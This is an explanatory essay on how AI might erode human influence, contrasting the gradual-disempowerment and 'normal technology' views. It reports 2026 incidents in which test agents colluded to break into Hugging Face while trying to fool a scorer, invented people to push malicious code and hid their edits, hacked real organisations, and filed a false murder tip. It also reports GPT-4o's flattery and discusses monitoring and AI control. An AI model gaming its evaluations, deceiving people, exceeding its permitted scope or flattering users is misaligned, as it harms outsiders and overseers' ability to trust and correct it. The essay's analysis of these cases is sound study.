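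The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in the 1980s. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had taken over their work. Unlike horses, people would start with votes, lawyers and savings, and could live on shares in AI companies, for instance. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's reply that English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. That took more than a century, though, and few landowners starved.

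Ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on the damage. AI systems could write, share and select ideas without people, and do it much faster. The main example in this argument about culture is Sydney, a moody, sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their articles became training data, and other companies' models can now fall into the role after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the writing, so Sydney is thin evidence that a culture could exist without them.

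Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even dictators depend on police who might refuse to shoot, and the need for educated workers has often led governments to pay for schools. If AI companies supplied most of the taxes, and machines did the policing and the paperwork, a government could ignore its citizens at much less risk. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier" states, which get their revenue from oil and are less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

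Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Using data going back to 1800, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported in 2011 that countries hadn't generally become less democratic as they came to rely on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil had made it harder for dictatorships to become democratic since about 1980, after governments took over the oil companies and kept the revenue. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Governments that don't need taxpayers may therefore be slow to grant new political rights without necessarily taking away existing ones. But even oil states need human soldiers, so we can't learn from them what a government that needed nobody would do.

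Kulveit and colleagues think that if one of these systems stopped serving people, the others could make things worse instead of correcting it. An AI company can spend its profits on lobbying and advertising, which may bring it lighter rules and bigger profits. If the government taxed the company and paid everyone an income, that would solve the immediate problem, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. If the government restricted harmful AI-made media, it would gain more control over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct power would help only if AI-made media hadn't already shaped what they wanted.

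One example is the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence governments and public opinion. But it eventually lost much of that influence, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022. Voters, juries and doctors still had power to use against it. The argument therefore depends on people losing their power before they recognise the problem, and no one has yet measured how quickly that could happen.

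Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the problem through measures such as AI's share of GDP and how many big corporate decisions AI systems make. They also propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and building AI "delegates" to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since a country that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing the outcome.

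Later in 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed the comparison with oil states in a series of essays called *The Intelligence Curse*. They were more hopeful about solutions and recommended building AI that makes individual workers more productive and that ordinary people can control.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of this picture. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change a great deal, but they reject technological determinism, especially "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future".

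They don't expect the changes to be predictable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published later that year, gives cars and social media as examples of technologies whose social effects nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. So they accept that AI will have unintended effects, but they think people can stay in charge.

They argue in part that a new method changes little until someone turns it into a useful product and people reorganise their work around it. Factories got little benefit from electric motors for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had learned to use, among other clues, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in its developer's tests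 but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

The other part concerns control. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change the world, and argue that people can let capability grow while limiting power. They admit that asking a person to approve every decision usually fails, because the person starts approving decisions without checking them or the firm loses to a less careful rival. But firms can audit a system before using it, give it access only to what a task requires, make its actions reversible, and shut it down automatically when something looks wrong. They expect more and more jobs to consist of this kind of supervision and of specifying what the AI should do.

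Narayanan and Kapoor also think careless firms will usually lose to careful ones. Waymo, a self-driving car company with a reputation for caution, has done better than its rivals Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. Cruise lost its licence, and Uber sold its self-driving business. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would put an agent in charge of anything important until it had done well at smaller tasks, which would reveal whether it had the wrong goals. For example, if a robot robbed a shop when sent to buy paperclips, its owner wouldn't trust it with more important work.

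In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that people will be slow to adopt advanced AI and that they can control it without first making sure it shares their aims. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system can't get round outside limits by improving its own design. It would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial, for example.

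*Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the word "normal". It argues that Narayanan seems to expect AI to become able to replace people in much of what they do over the next few decades, and that such a technology would be unlike any before it, even if it arrived slowly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

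In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI has affected jobs slowly, but he thinks its unpredictable abilities could justify strict limits on what companies release. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), keeps their thesis but makes clear that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from deliberate misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. They propose strengthening defences in places such as hospitals and power grids. They argue that restricting AI models would gain only a few months before freely available ones caught up.

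If attackers don't have to wait, neither would an agent that had escaped its owner's control. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on the same defences against both. That seems sensible, but it means their evidence about slow adoption gives no reassurance about the kind of agent Christiano described.

### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the public argument is about how fast people are adopting AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide. These figures predate many of today's agents, so they are weak evidence about how quickly firms will adopt such agents. They still count against *AI 2027*, whose scenario depends on rapid change, but not against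 Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which could take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether people will remain useful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and people move on to more valuable work, as happened with earlier machines. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines could each do only a few things, so there was always other work for people to do. Thompson points out that even jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI have had rising employment and wages. This fits the normal-technology view but doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, because in a model they use as an illustration, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete. Better evidence would be whether people who lose work to AI find other jobs that pay as well, and whether labour's share of GDP falls.

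Narayanan and Kapoor have also made predictions that could count against their view if wrong. They don't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They object that subjects in some persuasion tests gave up nothing, or only a £20 bonus that went to charity, and many people give to charity anyway.

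Whether control lasts depends on how well tests predict behaviour. Starting with small tasks will expose a robot that steals paperclips, but not necessarily a system that behaves well because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a system's inner workings, which is much harder to do with a dishonest employee. Control also depends on how reliable agents are, since a business can't easily rely on one that gets 95 invoices out of 100 right if it can't tell which five are wrong. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote a paper proposing to measure reliability separately from accuracy. If reliability lags behind, firms have a good reason to keep people in charge, though that reason will weaken as reliability improves.

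The two sides also disagree about whether competition hurts careless companies or cautious ones, and the evidence suggests it depends on the kind of harm. A self-driving car crash happens at a known time and place, and a regulator can suspend the company's licence the next day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently, because social problems are very hard to trace to a particular feed. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be at least as hard to trace, so the success of careful self-driving car companies gives little reason to expect competition to prevent it.

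Military competition may be a bigger exception. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is secret and it needs its own study. But a government has the strongest reason to give up human control in war if a rival does so first, as Japan's government had reason to buy steamships after 1853.

They also acknowledge in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves. Self-improvement could leave regulators and employers much less time to learn how to supervise each new system, even though it wouldn't remove the need for drug trials or building permits.

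## What have AI agents done so far that nobody intended?

Critch's production web is imaginary, and Christiano was guessing in 2019 when he described what training might produce. In 2026, AI companies and a British government institute published accounts of real agents doing things nobody had asked them to do. Some had broken into other people's computers, and one had sent the police a false tip about a murder. Most of the serious cases happened while developers or evaluators were testing the agents, so the cases are better evidence of what agents can do than of what they usually do.

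### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had wanted to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software, so it gave each agent a practice program to break into. The agents were supposed to work separately, and each had to bring back a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had succeeded.

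OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most apparently neither communicated with other agents nor joined the attack.

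Because of a human mistake, some of the practice programs had no flaw that an agent could use in the required way, which made the task impossible. One agent with an impossible task set up a message board and asked for help. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood investigator, reports that within four hours the agents found a general way to produce correct flags without solving the tasks.

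The agents could probably have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected an automatic scorer to check how they had got each flag. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and some went into Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. METR thinks finding those clues, more than stealing the answers, was the main motive for the attack.

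This counts as goal pursuit if the test is whether something changes its behaviour when its usual route is blocked. Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for a way to cheat, and when they expected the cheat to fail, they tried to alter the evidence. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others, though many of these agents already had little chance of passing.

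OpenAI still set the goal through the tasks it assigned, and the agents chose the means. That is closer to Wiener's warning about the monkey's paw than to Christiano's influence-seeking systems. But the investigators didn't study how training had produced the behaviour, so they couldn't rule out that the agents also had other goals.

For a few days, the message board also reinforced its own growth, because each agent that posted there made it more useful to the next. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and over 90% of them soon joined the attack. One reason they gave in their written reasoning was a general inclination to help their "peers". But OpenAI had started all of these agents, and the attack faded when many of their runs ended on 12 July. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day.

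METR's findings have limits. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they left much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope and could remove confidential details. One reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation under such restrictive terms. The same page describes an agent that read about the attack, judged it malicious and refused to take part, so agents in the same test didn't all behave alike.

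### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for the government. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system where agents were trying to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of the test's 122 runs, agents had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions and found no resulting harm.

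In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 actions. It went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, compared with 1 of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs by five other models. As at OpenAI, some of the tasks were set up wrongly, so they appeared impossible to solve within the rules. But AISI found that agents sometimes went beyond the test even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

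Anthropic later checked whether other models would have done the same. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic restarted models from the same point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0–13%. The model made a large difference, so the circumstances alone don't explain the attack. Every replay began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% isn't the chance of an attack in a fresh test.

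It is less clear whether the agent understood that its targets were real. AISI first described the evidence as mixed. Kumari reports that in October the institute said Mythos 5 had continued even after being told repeatedly that a target was a real person with no part in the test. The agent often acknowledged that continuing could cause harm, but its reasoning also often treated real targets as simulated. Confusion may therefore explain some of the behaviour, but correcting it didn't reliably make the agent stop.

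### How common are such incidents?

Fortune (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found three in which the models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

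These numbers suggest that agents rarely do this by accident, but they can't be compared directly with AISI's one in five. Anthropic's count includes many runs in which the agent had no internet connection and so couldn't have attacked anyone outside the test. In all four incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the connection wrongly and Claude could reach the internet. Anthropic also used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that its first filter picked out, and a model might miss behaviour that it tends to excuse.

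A less serious case began on 18 July, when a Claude model taking part in an automated test on randomly chosen websites filled in a form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police site. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). A spam filter caught the message before any detective read it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) says Anthropic didn't discover what had happened until 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

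*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents collected public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and then posted it elsewhere on the internet, which nobody had told them to do. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and still had a huge amount of data to search, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack was the worst case it had found.

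### How much do the test conditions explain?

The best reason to discount these incidents is that the testers had made them easier. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to know the most the models could do. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The public can't use the models in that form. The agents also did little lasting damage despite their effort, and according to METR they never found a general way to fool the scorer they had focused on so heavily.

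However, the testers had also expected to keep the agents within bounds, and several failed to do so. AISI wrote that in some cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and that the outcome depended on alert people rather than technical barriers. The maintainer who rejected the code for a public project was careful, but a tired one might have approved it. The argument from test conditions also weakened during the year. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national health database while doing research, which sounds much more like an ordinary job than a hacking test.

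In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", which is a personal judgement about future systems. The attack shows that a large group of agents can do serious things their developer didn't intend, but not that the developer can no longer stop them.

### The pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. OpenAI halted development of its newest models in the summer, after the attack on Hugging Face, and again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says Anthropic moved some teams to other work until they had met security requirements. The companies also delayed some releases or initially limited them to selected partners.

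The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before it resumed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a separate review by METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes.

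Anthropic also kept releasing models, including Mythos 5.2, which was out by November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, introduced it as the world's most powerful model.

So people could still turn the machines off, and they did, which is good evidence that AI had not escaped control in 2026. But a pause is much easier than the reversals described earlier, such as the end of CFCs. Each company decided when to stop and restart, and expected to keep selling the product. No authority bound both companies, and either could have lost ground to the other by waiting longer.

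### Groups of models in the laboratory

METR doubts that even a very persistent agent could have done alone some of what the agents in the Hugging Face attack did together. Laboratory experiments can show more precisely how a group comes to differ from its members. In "Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations" (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had populations of language models play a naming game. In each round, two models each picked a name, usually a single letter, from a list. They gained points if they picked the same one and lost points if they didn't. Each model could see only its own last few rounds, and nobody told it that it was part of a larger group.

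The groups of models soon agreed on one name, as people do in similar experiments. More surprisingly, groups often favoured a particular name even when their models had chosen evenly between the options in individual tests before playing, so those tests alone would not have revealed the preference.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 24 models use either A or B, 12 of each. Whenever two models disagree, each independently picks a name to use from then on, choosing A with a probability of 55% and B with 45%. A disagreement adds a user of A with a probability of $0.55^2$, or about 30%, and removes one with a probability of $0.45^2$, or about 20%. Otherwise the numbers stay the same. The chance that the whole group ends up using A is

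$$\frac{1}{1+(0.45/0.55)^{24}} \approx 0.99.$$

The models interact so many times that a bias too small to notice in one interaction nearly determines the group's outcome. This would happen even if their first choices were evenly split.

Ashery and colleagues also added a few models that always used a different name. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched to that name, though the number needed varied greatly between models. These effects were unintended and somewhat self-reinforcing, since each model that adopts a name makes it a better choice for the others. The models were playing only for points in a game, and they are now old.

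Agents in a group don't always influence each other so strongly. Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and became famous within days because agents seemed to be founding religions and plotting against people. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents. "The Moltbook Illusion" (Ning Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to distinguish agents running on their own schedule from those that people were prompting. It found that none of the famous episodes clearly began with an agent acting by itself.

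Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou also studied Moltbook in "Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?" (2026). They found that the agents hardly changed in response to one another and didn't arrive at shared views, despite a vast number of posts. The result may differ from the naming game because nothing on Moltbook rewarded agreement. The agents on OpenAI's message board had similar tasks and expected the same scorer to grade them, so they had much more reason to work together.

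### The flattering chatbot

A language model can also affect many people without using any tools. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users noticed that it praised almost everything they said, including some plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It said that it had given users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more weight in training, and that this had probably weakened other signals that kept flattery in check.

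OpenAI wanted users to like the answers, and the flattery was a by-product. It was partly foreseeable, since some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its other tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users objected. Some said they had lost a friend. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Users had campaigned to keep the model, much as motorists' clubs defended the car, partly because they liked its agreeable manner. OpenAI had trained it on people's approval, but nobody has shown that it was trying to win supporters.

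The users' victory lasted until February 2026, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was still a lot of people, given ChatGPT's size, but they could switch to other chatbots and had no way to make OpenAI keep this one. They had far less power to keep GPT-4o than a household in a suburb without buses has to keep its roads.

### Machine-written text online

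The most widespread change is probably in what people read. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024, language models helped write about 24% of the text in corporate press releases and 18% of the text in consumer complaints about financial companies. The marketing firm Graphite checked 65,000 online articles with an AI detector and reported in 2025 that roughly half of new articles were written mainly by AI.

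The detector wrongly flagged about 4% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed under 1% of articles that Graphite had generated itself. If those error rates hold for the whole sample, a measured AI share of 50% means a true share of about 48%, so the errors matter little. A bigger problem is AI text that a person has edited, which no detector classifies reliably. Counting articles also doesn't measure how many people read them. Graphite found that people wrote about 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results.

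People chose to produce this text because it was cheap, and few of them were trying to change the web as a whole. The total is an unintended effect, like the congestion that commuters cause together. The growth of machine-written text could also sustain itself if writers had to use AI to keep up with competitors who did. But in Graphite's data, the share grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared and then levelled off from about May 2024, which isn't what we would expect from runaway growth.

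ChatGPT may also affect how people talk. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that speakers in academic talks and podcasts used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some of the speakers were presumably reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write. New models then learn from text that older models have written or influenced. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models get worse when trained repeatedly on machine-written text, although later work found that keeping human writing in the training data largely prevents this.

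### AI that speeds up AI research

The best candidate for self-reinforcing growth is AI research at the AI companies. If AI models help researchers build better models, those can help more with the next ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), describes a METR investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's contribution to the research.

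Mowshowitz writes that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That requires each improvement to keep speeding up the next, even as the remaining problems get harder. METR saw no sign of a slowdown, but Anthropic removed its analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders can't check the most important part. The process also depends on people who pay for the computers and decide what to train. Unlike the drivers and grocers who built up the car system, a few managers could interrupt it, as OpenAI's did for 11 days.

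So far, none of this has changed a society as much as the car did. The agents' break-ins led to security repairs and investigations, and machine-written text has changed a good deal of what is online, but neither has made people move house or reorganise their towns. It is too early to rule out such effects, because these agents are very new. In 1910, when the Ford Model T had been on sale for two years, pedestrians still walked freely in most American streets.
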